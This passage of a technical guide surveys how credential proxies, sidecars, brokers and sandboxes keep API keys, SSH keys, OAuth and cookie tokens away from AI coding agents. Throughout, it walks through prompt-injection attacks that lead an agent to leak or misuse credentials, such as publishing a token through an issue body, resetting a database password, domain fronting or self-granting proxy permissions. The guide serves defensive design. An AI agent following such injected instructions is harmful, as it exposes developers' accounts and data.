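*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) proposes this design for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit on March 11, 2026 had found credentials in files on the agents' machines. One agent's `.bashrc`, which the shell runs at startup, exported 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. On that machine and one other, any local account could read `openclaw.json`, which held the agent's stored credentials. A third machine's `.bashrc` exported an Amazon key, and two of the three machines also had `.env` files in their workspaces. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

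The company fixed the most serious findings the same day by removing the exports and tightening the file permissions. The cleanup saved backups of the `.bashrc` files, which presumably still contained the keys, and Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys.

Maiti's design keeps credentials out of the agent's container, so the agent can't leave them in a `.bashrc`. They are held in a sidecar, a second container that runs next to the agent's. The agent sends its model requests to `localhost:8443`, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards them to `api.anthropic.com`. The sidecar also holds the tokens for GitHub and other services, and limits the rate, size and destination of requests.

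The two containers don't share files, but they share a network address because they run in one pod (a group of containers in the cluster software Kubernetes). Kubernetes applies network rules to a whole pod, so the rule that lets the sidecar reach GitHub also lets the agent reach it. The agent would connect without the company's token, but it could use one that an attacker supplies.

Maiti, an executive at the company, says in the paper's abstract that the architecture is deployed and reports 90 days of results, but the body of the paper doesn't support this. It calls the Kubernetes design the current migration target, lists `.env` files as the credential storage on the hardened machines, and reports dated events from February 3 to March 11, a span of 36 days. The audit is useful evidence of how keys end up scattered across even a small fleet, but the paper has no results for the sidecar.

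### Route all web traffic through the proxy

A coding agent calls too many services for an operator to change each address. The usual alternative, shown in the trace, is a forward proxy that programs find through the variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Anthropic lists curl, pip, npm and Git among the tools that use these variables. The operator has to set them and install the CA. If the proxy doesn't terminate TLS, it only relays encrypted traffic and can't add a credential.

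Some programs ignore the variables. `fetch()`, the standard function for web requests in Node.js, ignores them by default, but in version 24 and later, setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` makes it use them. If the sandbox allows connections that bypass the proxy, the request reaches the service with the placeholder and the service rejects it. The secret is safe, but the command fails, and a hostile program could use the same route to send out stolen files.

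OpenClaw's proxy has this gap. According to its documentation, a process can ignore the variables and open its own connection. OpenClaw therefore relies mainly on the placeholders, which are useless outside the proxy, and treats its list of permitted hosts as an extra safeguard.

A builder can close the gap by removing every route except the proxy, so that a program that ignores the proxy settings fails to connect. Anthropic's example container has no network, only a socket to the proxy. The proxy variables normally name a port rather than a socket, so the container also needs a small relay between the two. Anthropic points out that this depends on file restrictions as well, because an agent that can change the wrong files may escape the sandbox and regain the network.

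With a transparent proxy, programs don't need proxy settings. The operator redirects outgoing connections at the network level, for example with the Linux tool `iptables`, so that even requests made with `fetch()` go through the proxy. Programs still have to accept the proxy's CA. The agent also has to run without administrative rights over the network, since it could use them to delete the redirection rules. A rule that redirects only TCP connections misses HTTP/3, a newer version of HTTP that uses UDP, so the operator should also block UDP traffic to the web.

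A transparent proxy receives no `CONNECT` message naming the destination. It can read a hostname at the start of the TLS connection, but the client supplies that name. A hostile program can put a permitted name there and a different one inside the encrypted request, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that terminates TLS can compare the two names. OpenShell does this even where the operator has set no rules about individual requests.

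OpenShell enforces the route from outside the sandbox. When it uses Docker, it disables the container's networking and carries connection requests over a private socket. Its virtual machines have no network device. On Kubernetes, the protection depends on the cluster's network plugin enforcing the rules, and NVIDIA tells operators to check that it does.

None of these arrangements works with a program that uses certificate pinning. Such a program contains a record of the certificate or CA it expects and rejects any other, even one on the sandbox's list. The operator can exempt the host from TLS termination, with `bypassHosts` in OpenClaw or `tls: skip` in OpenShell, but then the proxy can't replace the placeholder, and the service rejects it. The operator has to find a different client, make the call outside the sandbox or give the program the real key.

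OpenClaw's proxy connects to services only over HTTP/1.1, so it doesn't work with those that require HTTP/2. It can replace a placeholder with the credential in the request that opens a WebSocket, a long-lived two-way connection, but not in the messages that follow. OpenShell can rewrite WebSocket text messages if the operator turns this on.

### Let a tool outside the sandbox make the call

A broker outside the sandbox can also make the authenticated request for the agent. The builder writes a custom tool or an MCP server that accepts a title and a body, and the broker sends them to GitHub with the token. In Anthropic's example, an MCP server for Git takes commands from the agent and passes them to a proxy on the host, which adds the credentials before contacting the remote repository.

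This avoids placeholders, fake certificates and pinning problems, because the program outside makes a normal connection. It also lets the builder decide what the tool returns to the agent. If GitHub returned an error containing the token, the tool could report only that the call had failed.

The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a tool for each action. The agent can't use `gh` or an existing deployment script, and its test suite can't call an authenticated service because only the model can use the tools. A shell command can still contact GitHub if the network rules allow it, but it has no token.

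Where a tool runs also affects whether the agent can get its key. Many MCP servers run under the developer's account with an API key in their environment. This hides the key from the model, but the agent's shell commands can still read it.

A tool works better for an agent that performs a few known actions, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund. For a coding agent with a shell, a forward proxy that is the agent's only route to the network is more practical. In either case, pointing the harness's base URL at a proxy is a good way to protect the model provider's key, since the harness usually has a setting for it.

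### Replace a placeholder or overwrite the header

Once a proxy can read a request, it can either write the credential into the authentication header, regardless of what the client put there, or look for a placeholder and replace it with the credential.

Overwriting the header requires very little from the agent. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a version in which the sandbox sends a plain request with no placeholder, and code outside the sandbox attaches the credential. The credential goes only into the header that the operator chose. But the operator has to specify the header and its format for every service, and a simple rule of this kind allows only one credential per host, so an agent with work and personal GitHub accounts can't tell the proxy which one to use.

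Overwriting the header also blocks one way to steal data. Suppose injected text gives the agent an attacker's GitHub token and tells it to copy private code to the attacker's repository. A proxy that only replaces placeholders may let this token through, but one that overwrites the header substitutes the developer's token, which normally can't write to that repository. The attacker could still tell the agent to post the code in a public issue.

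Replacing a placeholder is more flexible because the client determines where the credential goes. NVIDIA's *Providers* gives two examples. A bot's token for the messaging service Telegram goes in the path of the address, as in `/bot<token>/sendMessage`, and a key for Google's YouTube interface can go after `key=` at the end of the address. In both cases the client builds the address with the placeholder, and OpenShell's proxy replaces it with the real value.

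The proxy sometimes has to decode a header before it can find the placeholder. Basic authentication, which Git and many package registries use, joins a username and password and encodes them in base64, a way of writing data with 64 printable characters. A plain text search of the encoded header would miss the placeholder. OpenShell and OpenClaw both decode the header, replace the placeholder and encode the result again. OpenClaw doesn't decode base64 anywhere else.

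In a large upload, a placeholder may be split between two pieces of data, so OpenClaw keeps the end of each piece until it has checked the next. Replacing a placeholder can also change the request's length, which the client has already stated in a header. If that length is 100 MiB or less, OpenClaw collects the whole body in memory, makes the replacements and sends the corrected length. It streams larger requests without stating a length, and some services reject these.

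If a proxy replaces a placeholder wherever it occurs in a request, the agent can expose the real credential by putting the placeholder somewhere public. For example, an attacker could inject an instruction to include the value of `GH_TOKEN` in a GitHub issue. The agent would write the placeholder into the issue's text and send the request to `api.github.com`, a permitted destination for the token. The proxy would then replace the placeholder in the text as well as in the header, and publish the real token. OpenClaw's documented behaviour includes replacement in request bodies, which would allow this.

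An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* described the same behaviour for custom secrets, with placeholders replaced anywhere in the request. In the current version, the proxy replaces them only in named headers. OpenShell rewrites request bodies only if the operator turns this on for a particular service. A builder should likewise limit replacement to the place where each service expects its credential.

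The client also has to accept the placeholder. Some agents won't start unless a variable such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` has a value, but any text will do. Others check the key's format, so Docker's custom secrets let the user choose a placeholder with the prefix and length of a real key. However, a secret scanner may report a realistic placeholder as a leak, and a person reading the transcript can't easily tell whether the key is real.

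If a proxy finds a placeholder it can't resolve, it should refuse the request instead of forwarding it. OpenShell returns an error, partly to keep the placeholder out of the service's logs. OpenClaw also refuses, and its error message includes the command that would allow the secret for that host. This is convenient for the developer, but an agent that can run the command outside a sandbox might grant itself the permission.

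The idea is older than coding agents. Fly.io, a company that hosts other people's applications, released a proxy called Tokenizer and described it in *Tokenized Tokens* as a way to inject secrets into calls to any outside service. According to the package listing on pkg.go.dev (2023), the client encrypts a secret with the proxy's public key and sends it with each request. The proxy decrypts it and adds it to the request. The encrypted data also specifies how the proxy must authenticate the client, so someone who steals a copy can't use it without passing that check.

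With this design, the proxy doesn't need a database of secrets, only its own private key. OpenClaw's placeholders similarly contain encrypted data that the proxy can decrypt and the agent can't, whereas Docker's `proxy-managed` is fixed text. In *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a post on Fly.io's forum, a user asks about putting Tokenizer in front of sandboxed agents. The post quotes the developer Simon Willison, who learned of Tokenizer after writing about a similar proxy in Deno Sandbox.

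### How the documented systems differ

Anthropic's guide describes a pattern for builders, while the other four systems below supply a working proxy.

| System | How requests reach the proxy | What the agent holds | Where the real value goes | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's guide | Base URL, proxy variables, transparent proxy or custom tool | Nothing | Usually a header | The builder has to supply the proxy |
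| OpenAI's hosted shell | OpenAI runs a sidecar | A name such as `$API_KEY` | Authorization headers for approved domains | The documentation doesn't describe a filter for replies |
| Docker Sandboxes | A proxy on the host intercepts them | `proxy-managed`, or a generated placeholder for a custom secret | The authentication header, or named headers for a custom secret | Plain HTTP requests get no credential |
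| OpenClaw | Proxy variables | An encrypted placeholder | Address, headers and body | Off by default, and programs can ignore the variables |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | The sandbox has no other route | A placeholder such as `openshell:resolve:env:<KEY>` | Header or address, and the body if the operator allows it | `tls: skip` turns replacement off |

OpenClaw's proxy is off by default and protects no credentials until the operator turns it on, restarts the Gateway and names the permitted hosts for each secret. Even then, it serves only commands that the Gateway runs on its own machine. Commands in OpenClaw's sandbox or on a remote machine get neither the proxy settings nor the placeholders.

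The operator therefore has to choose between sandboxing a command and letting it use the proxy, because only commands outside the sandbox can use it. Only its owner can open the folder with the proxy's CA, so an operator who also wants real separation has to run the agent's commands under another account.

OpenAI's hosted shell runs commands in containers on OpenAI's servers, with no network access by default. An administrator lists the domains an organization may use. Each request to the model can allow some or all of those domains and attach secrets to them. According to OpenAI, the model and the container receive only a name such as `$API_KEY`, not the raw value.

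That claim may not hold for most of OpenAI's code examples. They have the model send the secret to `httpbin.org/headers`, a test address that returns the headers it receives, and then report the reply. If the sidecar inserts the real value and doesn't filter the reply, the value will appear in the tool result. Most of these examples use a dummy value, so exposing it does no harm. One example, for Java, discards the reply and prints only a status code, which is safer to copy. Docker's proxy checks replies for custom secrets it has inserted and masks them, although Docker warns that it can miss some transformed values.

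For agents that run on a customer's own machines, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping outside credentials in a "credential broker", here a proxy that inserts them into approved requests. One key stays inside the environment, where agent-generated code can read it, but it can only connect environments to OpenAI's service. The customer's main API key stays outside.

The products also differ in how they fetch the real value. E2B, which runs sandboxes for agents, looks up the current value for each matching request, so a replacement key takes effect immediately. Docker can run a command on the host, such as `gh auth token`, and by default reuses the result for 55 minutes, so a developer who revokes a token and creates a new one may see requests fail until the proxy fetches the new one.

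Docker also warns users to keep these helper programs, and anything they load, out of folders the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could edit the helper, and the host would run the edited version with the developer's full access the next time the proxy needed a token.

Such documentation describes what a product is meant to do but doesn't show that it works. Kenney and colleagues did test their own company's vault from inside the sandbox. Their code requested the current user's details from GitHub without sending an `Authorization` header, and GitHub returned an authenticated account, so something outside the process had added the token. Echo services received no token, and OpenAI's interface reported a missing credential even while the GitHub connection was active. The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing. The researchers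 didn't test redirects or a permitted site that turned hostile.

One of the two connections, to the economic statistics database FRED, failed because the vault's settings put the key in an `Authorization` header. FRED requires the key as a parameter in the URL, so it returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work until someone corrected the settings.

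## Handle credentials that a web proxy cannot simply insert

A credential proxy can replace a placeholder only if it can find it in the request. This works for a GitHub token because `gh` copies the token into a header. Other clients use their secret to compute a signature or some other proof and send only the result. If they are given a placeholder, the result is wrong and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace.

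Sometimes the service sends a credential to the client. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's proxy doesn't rewrite cookies, binary WebSocket messages or anything in a reply. A login reply that contains a new token therefore brings a real credential into the sandbox.

### Signed requests

AWS clients sign their requests with Signature Version 4 (SigV4). The secret access key never leaves the client. The client uses it in an HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a fixed-length value that nobody can compute without the key. AWS repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results.

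AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header* includes an example with a dummy key. A client wants the first ten bytes of `test.txt` from a storage bucket:

1. The client writes the request in a fixed layout: the method, path, query, headers, names of the signed headers and a hash of the body. It then hashes this text, which gives a value starting with `7344ae5b`.
2. It combines that hash with the algorithm's name, the time and a scope, `20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request`, which names the date, region and service. The result is the string to sign.
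3. It derives a signing key from the secret in four steps:

```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, "20130524")
k2          = HMAC(k1, "us-east-1")
k3          = HMAC(k2, "s3")
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
```

4. It computes `HMAC(signing key, string to sign)`, which gives a signature starting with `f0e8bdb8`. The signature goes into the `Authorization` header with the scope and the access key ID, which identifies the key but isn't secret.

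Now suppose the secret in the sandbox is the word `placeholder`. The first line of the derivation gives a different `k1`, which changes everything after it, and the client sends the wrong 64-character signature. The word `placeholder` appears nowhere in the request. The proxy could swap in the real access key ID, but AWS would still reject the signature.

The proxy therefore has to sign the request again. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes a design in which the client signs with placeholder keys and OpenShell's proxy replaces that signature with one made with the real keys. The operator names the AWS service in the proxy's rules, and the proxy usually gets the region from the hostname. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin*, an add-on for another credential proxy, reads both the service and the region from the scope in the client's signature, so one rule can cover every AWS service the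 client uses. The plugin also works with other companies' storage services that use SigV4, such as Cloudflare R2.

Some AWS services that span several regions use SigV4a, a variant of SigV4 in which the client signs with a private key derived from the secret. Aembit, which sells access management for software, says its proxy chooses between the two methods based on the destination.

The main drawback is how this handles large uploads. If the signature covers the body, the proxy has to receive the whole body before it can send the headers. OpenShell holds up to 10 MiB and rejects anything larger. S3, Amazon's storage service, also accepts the string `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` in place of the body's hash, which lets the proxy forward a large file as it arrives, while TLS still protects the file in transit.

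Clients can also sign an upload piece by piece, and OpenShell's proxy can't reproduce those signatures. It can forward unsigned pieces, but Varlock's plugin blocks both kinds. According to Varlock, current AWS client libraries upload to S3 in a blocked format by default, so a developer has to set `requestChecksumCalculation` to `WHEN_REQUIRED` before uploads will work. A general-purpose proxy may be an alternative, but Envoy's *AWS Request Signing* still describes the signing feature as experimental.

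Re-signing doesn't help with pre-signed URLs, which are links that let someone without an AWS account download or upload a file. The client computes the link locally, without sending a request that the proxy could re-sign, so a placeholder key produces a link that doesn't work. If an agent needs to share files this way, a broker outside the sandbox has to create the links.

A builder could instead give the sandbox the derived signing key, though signing again at the proxy is usually better. AWS suggests sharing this key among servers so the secret can stay in one place. The key from the example works only for S3 in one region, and for at most seven days, but an attacker could copy it and use it for that long. AWS's standard clients also expect the original secret, so someone would have to write the signing code.

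### SSH and Git

SSH is a protocol for logging in to other machines, and Git can use it to reach GitHub. The client proves its identity by signing data with a private key, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. The signed data includes an identifier for that connection, so a proxy can't reuse the signature on its own connection.

A builder has four main options.

| Arrangement | What the sandbox holds | What an attacker can do | Main cost |
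|---|---|---|---|
| Key file | The private key | Copy the key and log in from elsewhere until someone removes it from the server | The key is exposed to every command |
| Forwarded SSH agent | A socket that returns signatures | Log in while connected to the socket | Every key loaded in the SSH agent is usable |
| Short-lived certificate | A temporary key and its certificate | Copy both and log in until the certificate expires | Every server has to accept the issuer |
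| Git proxy | A limited credential for the proxy | Use Git within the proxy's rules | Someone has to build and run it, and it handles only Git |

An SSH agent is a small program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds private keys and signs data on request. Docker's *Credentials* explains that if the host has an SSH agent running and `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` set, Docker Sandboxes forwards the agent's socket into the sandbox. Programs there can request signatures but can't read or copy the keys.

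If the developer has loaded a key for a production server, injected text can still make the AI agent log in to that server, unless the sandbox's network rules block the connection. The AI agent can also use the same socket to sign Git commits in the developer's name. A builder who forwards a socket should start a separate SSH agent for the sandbox and load only the key the job needs. For work on one GitHub project, that can be a deploy key, which gives access to a single repository.

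With a certificate, the sandbox generates a temporary key pair, and an outside service signs a statement that the public key belongs to a certain user for, say, ten minutes. The certificate can also list the network addresses from which the server should accept it, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. This suits a company that runs its own servers and can configure them all to trust the signing service. It works with a hosted service only if that service supports such certificates.

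For Git, it is often easiest to avoid SSH. Git can also use HTTPS with a token in the header, which an ordinary credential proxy can replace. One line of Git configuration makes it use HTTPS even for repositories that were set up with an SSH address:

`git config --global url."https://github.com/".insteadOf "git@github.com:"`

An ordinary proxy attaches the token to a push to any branch of a permitted repository, because the branch name is in the request body in Git's own format, which only a proxy that understands Git can read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the Git proxy used by Claude Code on the web. The Git client in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the contents of the request, for example to make sure that a push goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token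 and forwards the request to GitHub.

Anthropic uses a similar proxy for Claude Tag, its agent for Slack. An administrator chooses which repositories a channel can access, and Anthropic says the proxy refuses requests for any other private repository. An attacker who takes over a session in either product could still push bad code to a permitted branch, but would have no GitHub token to steal.

### Databases

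Database clients don't normally use HTTP, so a web proxy can't interpret their logins. Many of these logins also don't send the password itself. In PostgreSQL's SCRAM login, for example, the server sends the client a random value. The client computes a proof from that value and the password, so a placeholder password produces a wrong proof.

The solution is a proxy that implements the database's protocol. The client connects to the proxy with no password or a dummy one. The proxy opens a second connection to the database, logs in with the real password, and then passes queries and results between the two connections. Existing tools such as `psql` can keep working because they connect to the proxy as they would to any database server.

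Each database has its own protocol, so an operator with PostgreSQL, MySQL and MongoDB needs a proxy that supports all three, or several proxies. Infisical says the proxy in *Agent Vault*, a product in preview, can authenticate database and SSH clients as well as web requests, and can log every SQL statement and SSH command.

Once the proxy has logged in, the agent can act as that database user, and a PostgreSQL user can normally change their own password with an `ALTER ROLE` command. An attacker could use injected text to make the agent set a password the attacker chose. The proxy's stored password would then stop working, and if the database accepts connections from the internet, the attacker could log in directly. The proxy should reject such commands, and the database should accept logins to this account only from the proxy's address. If the agent only has to read data, the account should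 have read-only access.

### Tokens inside WebSocket messages

A WebSocket connection starts as an ordinary web request, and then the two sides exchange messages in a different format. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, checks credentials on the opening request and doesn't repeat the check for each message. When a service expects its token in the opening request, a credential proxy can insert it in the usual way.

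A bot on Discord, a chat service, must send its token after it opens the connection, in a message called IDENTIFY. This caused a failure in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw in an OpenShell sandbox. The rules for Discord's server included `tls: skip`, which long-lived connections had needed, so the proxy forwarded the encrypted traffic without reading it. Discord received the text `openshell:resolve:env:DISCORD_BOT_TOKEN` instead of a token and closed the connection with code 4004, which means that authentication failed.

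The user who reported the fault wrote the real token into OpenClaw's configuration file inside the sandbox, and the bot connected without any change to the network rules. That was a good way to find the cause, but when a proxy doesn't support a service, a developer under pressure may do the same and leave the real credential in the sandbox.

The report suggested three repairs. The proxy could replace placeholders inside messages, programs in the sandbox could request the real value from OpenShell, or OpenShell could put the real value in the environment from the start. Only the first repair keeps the token out of the sandbox.

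An NVIDIA engineer, ericksoa (2026), proposed code for that first approach in *fix(sandbox): rewrite credential placeholders in websocket text frames*. WebSocket clients mask each message by combining it with a four-byte value, and may also split or compress it. The proxy has to undo all of this, replace the placeholder and encode the message again. Some compression modes keep material from earlier messages to shorten later ones, so the proxy would have to retain text that might include the secret. The proposed code refuses those modes, and closes the connection if a message is malformed or contains a placeholder it can't resolve.

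The engineer compared the code with established WebSocket libraries and found it weaker in several ways, mainly because it hadn't been tested with Autobahn, the standard WebSocket test suite. OpenShell has since adopted the feature, and in a later test, OpenShell 0.0.44 delivered the real token to a stand-in for Discord's server. However, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* lists Discord's WebSocket traffic as uninspected, so operators should check that the login works in the version they install.

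Another option is to run the Discord connection outside the sandbox, in a broker that receives messages for the agent and posts its replies. This requires writing the broker, but it avoids parsing and rebuilding Discord's traffic in a proxy.

### Cloud metadata services

The metadata service on a cloud machine, usually at `169.254.169.254`, gives the machine's credentials to any process that can reach it, because it treats a request from the machine as proof of identity. On AWS, the reply contains an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token.

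The first step is to block the metadata address. OpenShell always blocks the range that contains it, and Anthropic blocks metadata addresses in Claude Tag's sandboxes even if an administrator permits all other hosts. Builders who write their own rules should check that they block the metadata service, since a rule that permits "everything" may include it.

Blocking the metadata address can break programs that look there for credentials. NemoClaw sets `AWS_EC2_METADATA_DISABLED=true` for every OpenClaw process so that AWS clients don't send requests that would fail. An AWS client with no credentials will usually stop before it contacts AWS, so the sandbox also needs placeholder keys. The client signs its request with these, and the proxy signs it again.

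The real credentials can still come from the metadata service as long as only the proxy's side can reach it. OpenShell's gateway, which runs outside the sandbox, can use the machine's role to request temporary AWS credentials for a narrower role. According to NVIDIA, the gateway stores the three credential values together, and the proxy uses them to sign requests. The operator has to define the narrower role, which is worth doing because a machine's own role often allows much more than one agent needs.

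### OAuth logins and refresh tokens

Many services use OAuth, a standard in which a user logs in through a browser and the program receives tokens instead of a password. When the access token expires, the program sends its longer-lived refresh token to the service's token address and gets a new access token in the reply.

A placeholder protects the refresh token only in outgoing requests. When a program in the sandbox sends the placeholder to the token endpoint, the proxy replaces it with the real refresh token in the request's body. The service then returns a real access token and may also return a new refresh token. Unless the proxy changes the reply, the program receives whatever tokens it contains.

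The refresh should therefore happen outside the sandbox. In NVIDIA's *Providers v2* design, OpenShell's gateway stores the refresh token separately from the credentials that the proxy can insert. The gateway gets a new access token before the old one expires and saves it for the proxy to use. If the service also returns a new refresh token, the gateway stores that too. The service's profile sets the address to which the gateway sends the refresh token, and the settings for an individual login can't override it. Otherwise, someone who could edit those settings could redirect the token to their own server.

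This works best if the gateway is the only program that uses that refresh token. Some services cancel a refresh token after one use, so if a program on the developer's laptop has a copy, whichever program refreshes first can log the other out. A separate login for the agent avoids this and lets the developer revoke the agent's access without losing their own.

The first login can also expose tokens. For Claude Code and Codex, Docker runs the OAuth login on the host, so the token doesn't enter the sandbox. NemoClaw has an optional set of network rules that lets Claude Code log in from inside the sandbox. The rules permit the request that exchanges the login code for tokens, and Claude Code receives the tokens in the sandbox. NVIDIA describes this as an exception for running Claude Code with its own credentials. It is convenient, but an attacker who controls the sandbox could take those tokens.

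A proxy could also intercept the reply, store the real tokens and give the program placeholders. But it would have to recognise every service's login replies, and programs that read information inside a token would fail. Many secret stores don't attempt this. OpenClaw's *SecretRef credential surface*, which lists the settings that can refer to a stored secret, covers only credentials the user supplies and excludes OAuth refresh tokens and anything resembling a login session. A user who moves every API key into such a store may therefore still have these tokens elsewhere on the machine.

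### Browser logins and cookies

Some services have no API, so the agent has to log in through a web page. If it types the password itself, the password has to be in its context. It is better to give the agent a tool that takes only the name of a saved login. A program outside the sandbox checks that the browser is on the right site, fills in the form and submits it. The tool then returns whether the login worked.

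The check has to use the page's actual address. Otherwise, an injected instruction could send the agent to a copy of the login page on an attacker's site, and the tool would enter the password there.

The harness also has to avoid reading the page while the password is in the form. A screenshot normally shows the password as dots, but many browser tools give the model the page's underlying text, which can include the contents of a password field. An agent that can run JavaScript in the page can also read the field. The filling program should pause the agent's access to the browser until the login is complete and the form is gone.

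After the login, the site gives the browser a session cookie. This cookie is a bearer token, and it often works without the password or a second login step until the session ends. Sites commonly mark such cookies `HttpOnly`, which stops scripts in the page from reading them. A program that controls the browser through its debugging interface, as many agent tools do, can still read them. The browser may also store cookies in its profile folder.

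The browser should therefore run outside the agent's sandbox, with a fresh profile for each job. The agent should get a few actions, such as opening a page, clicking and typing, and no access to the debugging interface or the profile folder. This is less flexible, because the agent can't use its own browser scripts. When the job ends, the harness should log out of the site before deleting the profile, since deleting the browser's copy of a cookie doesn't cancel other copies.

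Even then, the agent can read whatever the account can display. Many services have a settings page where a logged-in user can create an API key, and the page shows the new key in plain text. An agent that uses this page gets a working credential in its context, which may last much longer than the session. The account should not have permission to create keys. If the service can't restrict that, the browser tool can block the settings pages.

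## Limit what the agent can do with a credential it cannot see

An attacker who controls an agent through injected text doesn't need to steal the GitHub token if the credential proxy attaches it to every request the agent sends. The small working example in ZenML's *04 credential proxy* has this weakness. A hijacked agent could read the proxy password and use it to make any call to a permitted host, though it could never read the real token.

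### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could give the compiler a filename for debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

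The compiler could not specify to the operating system that it was using its own authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and can't pass on a permission they don't have.

A coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the developer's access to GitHub and reads issues written by strangers. If a stranger's issue persuades the agent to send a request, the proxy receives the same kind of request the developer might have wanted.

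Hiding the token still helps, because an attacker can then misuse it but not steal it. *Delegation Without Trust*, a study of systems with several agents, lists theft and misuse as separate threats (2026). An attacker who steals a token can use it from any machine until it expires or someone revokes it. If only the proxy has the token, the attacker has to work through the agent, and loses access when the developer stops the sandbox or deletes the proxy's rule. In Maiti's sidecar design, for example, an intruder in the agent's container could use the proxy but couldn't take the keys.

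Revoking an agent's access doesn't always take effect at once. Permit.io's gateway can relay an encrypted connection without reading it. According to the company's *Security* page, traffic on such a connection continues after the operator revokes access, until the client closes the connection or it times out from inactivity. Stopping the agent also leaves some damage in place, such as an attacker's public key that the agent added to a repository.

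Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their company's vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and for a connection with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the order of the reductions is believable because an agent can still use a token stored in a vault to delete a repository if the token permits it.

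### Host, method and path

The most important limit is destination binding, which attaches a credential only to requests for named hosts. A builder should use exact hostnames where possible, because a pattern such as `*.example.com` lets the credential go to any matching host, which is dangerous if the service lets customers choose their own subdomains. fnox lets a star match exactly one part of a hostname and rejects patterns as broad as `*.com`.

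A permitted hostname can also lead to the wrong machine, because DNS, which turns hostnames into network addresses, could return the address of an internal service. Both fnox and Permit.io's gateway refuse private addresses, although fnox lets the operator permit particular ones. They connect only to an address they have checked, since a second lookup could return a different one.

Products differ in how they handle requests to hosts that have no rule. By default, fnox refuses the request, while Varlock lets it through without a credential, which protects the key but lets the agent send files anywhere. Permit.io's gateway refuses such a request before looking up the hostname, because the lookup itself can leak stolen data that an attacker has put in the hostname.

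The next check is the HTTP method. By convention, GET reads something, POST creates it and DELETE removes it, so a rule that permits only GET makes a powerful token almost read-only. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for web interfaces, break this convention by accepting both reads and writes as POST requests to one address. GitHub has a REST interface, which follows the convention, and a GraphQL one, which `gh issue create` uses. It is easier to permit some actions and refuse others if the agent uses `gh api` to call the REST interface, where issues, files and keys have separate paths.

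Path rules need some care because the same path can be written in several ways. If a rule blocks `/v1/refunds/` on a payment service, the agent could instead request `/v1/charges/../refunds/x`, where `..` means "go up one level", or `/v1/%72efunds/x`, where `%72` stands for the letter r. The server may treat both as refunds. According to Varlock's *Proxy routing rules*, the proxy converts each path to a standard form, checks that form and sends it to the service. It rejects paths that different servers might read differently, such as those with an encoded slash.

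Varlock's matching is still case-sensitive, so a block on `/refunds` would miss `/Refunds` on a service that treats the two as the same path. A list of permitted paths is safer than a list of blocked ones because the proxy rejects any spelling that doesn't match the list.

### The insertion point

A rule should also name the insertion point, the one place in the request where the proxy may put the real credential. As the GitHub issue example showed, a proxy that replaces placeholders wherever they appear in the request can publish the token.

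By default, Varlock replaces a placeholder in any header except those that services often log or forward, such as `User-Agent` and `Referer`. Naming the `Authorization` header is better, because some services pass custom headers on to other companies. Varlock also blocks a request if the placeholder appears more than once in any place the operator names.

Counting copies isn't enough for a request body, since an attacker needs only one copy in the wrong field. Varlock therefore makes the operator name the field, such as `client_secret` in an OAuth login. For formats Varlock can't read, the operator can have it search the whole body, but Varlock warns against this where a service stores or forwards what it receives.

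When Varlock finds a placeholder in a part of the request where replacement isn't allowed, it normally forwards the placeholder unchanged and logs it. Agents often quote their own environment variables in the conversation, which the harness resends with each call, so a proxy that refused all such requests would stop the agent from working. The placeholder is useless to whoever receives it, and the operator can see in the log where it appeared.

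### The request body

A request can have the right host, method and path but still do harm because of its content. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) studied this problem in the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools or actions an agent can use, but by default none of them checks whether the particular amount or account in a call is permitted.

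He then ran a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain executed it against a mock payment system. His own program, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

ScopeGate also blocked all 48 of his prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that had 40 tries and could see why each one failed. An earlier version refused amounts greater than the limit but let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is never greater than anything. Other builders could easily make the same mistake. The current version accepts only finite numbers within the permitted range.

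This was a small test of the author's own program, with only ten legitimate calls to check for wrong refusals. The logic is sound, though, because an account is either on ScopeGate's list or not. The operator supplies the list, and nothing the model writes can change it.

Free text is much harder to check. A proxy can require that a new GitHub issue contain only a title and a description, and it can limit their length, but it can't reliably detect private code in the description. A length limit slows the theft of a whole project, but a password is short enough to fit within it.

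*DelegateGuard* (2026) argues more generally that narrow permissions can't prevent every such failure and that a system also needs rules about content. For many builders, the simplest rule is not to let one agent both read private data and write somewhere public. The GitLost attack depended on a workflow that could do both.

### Rate limits and approval

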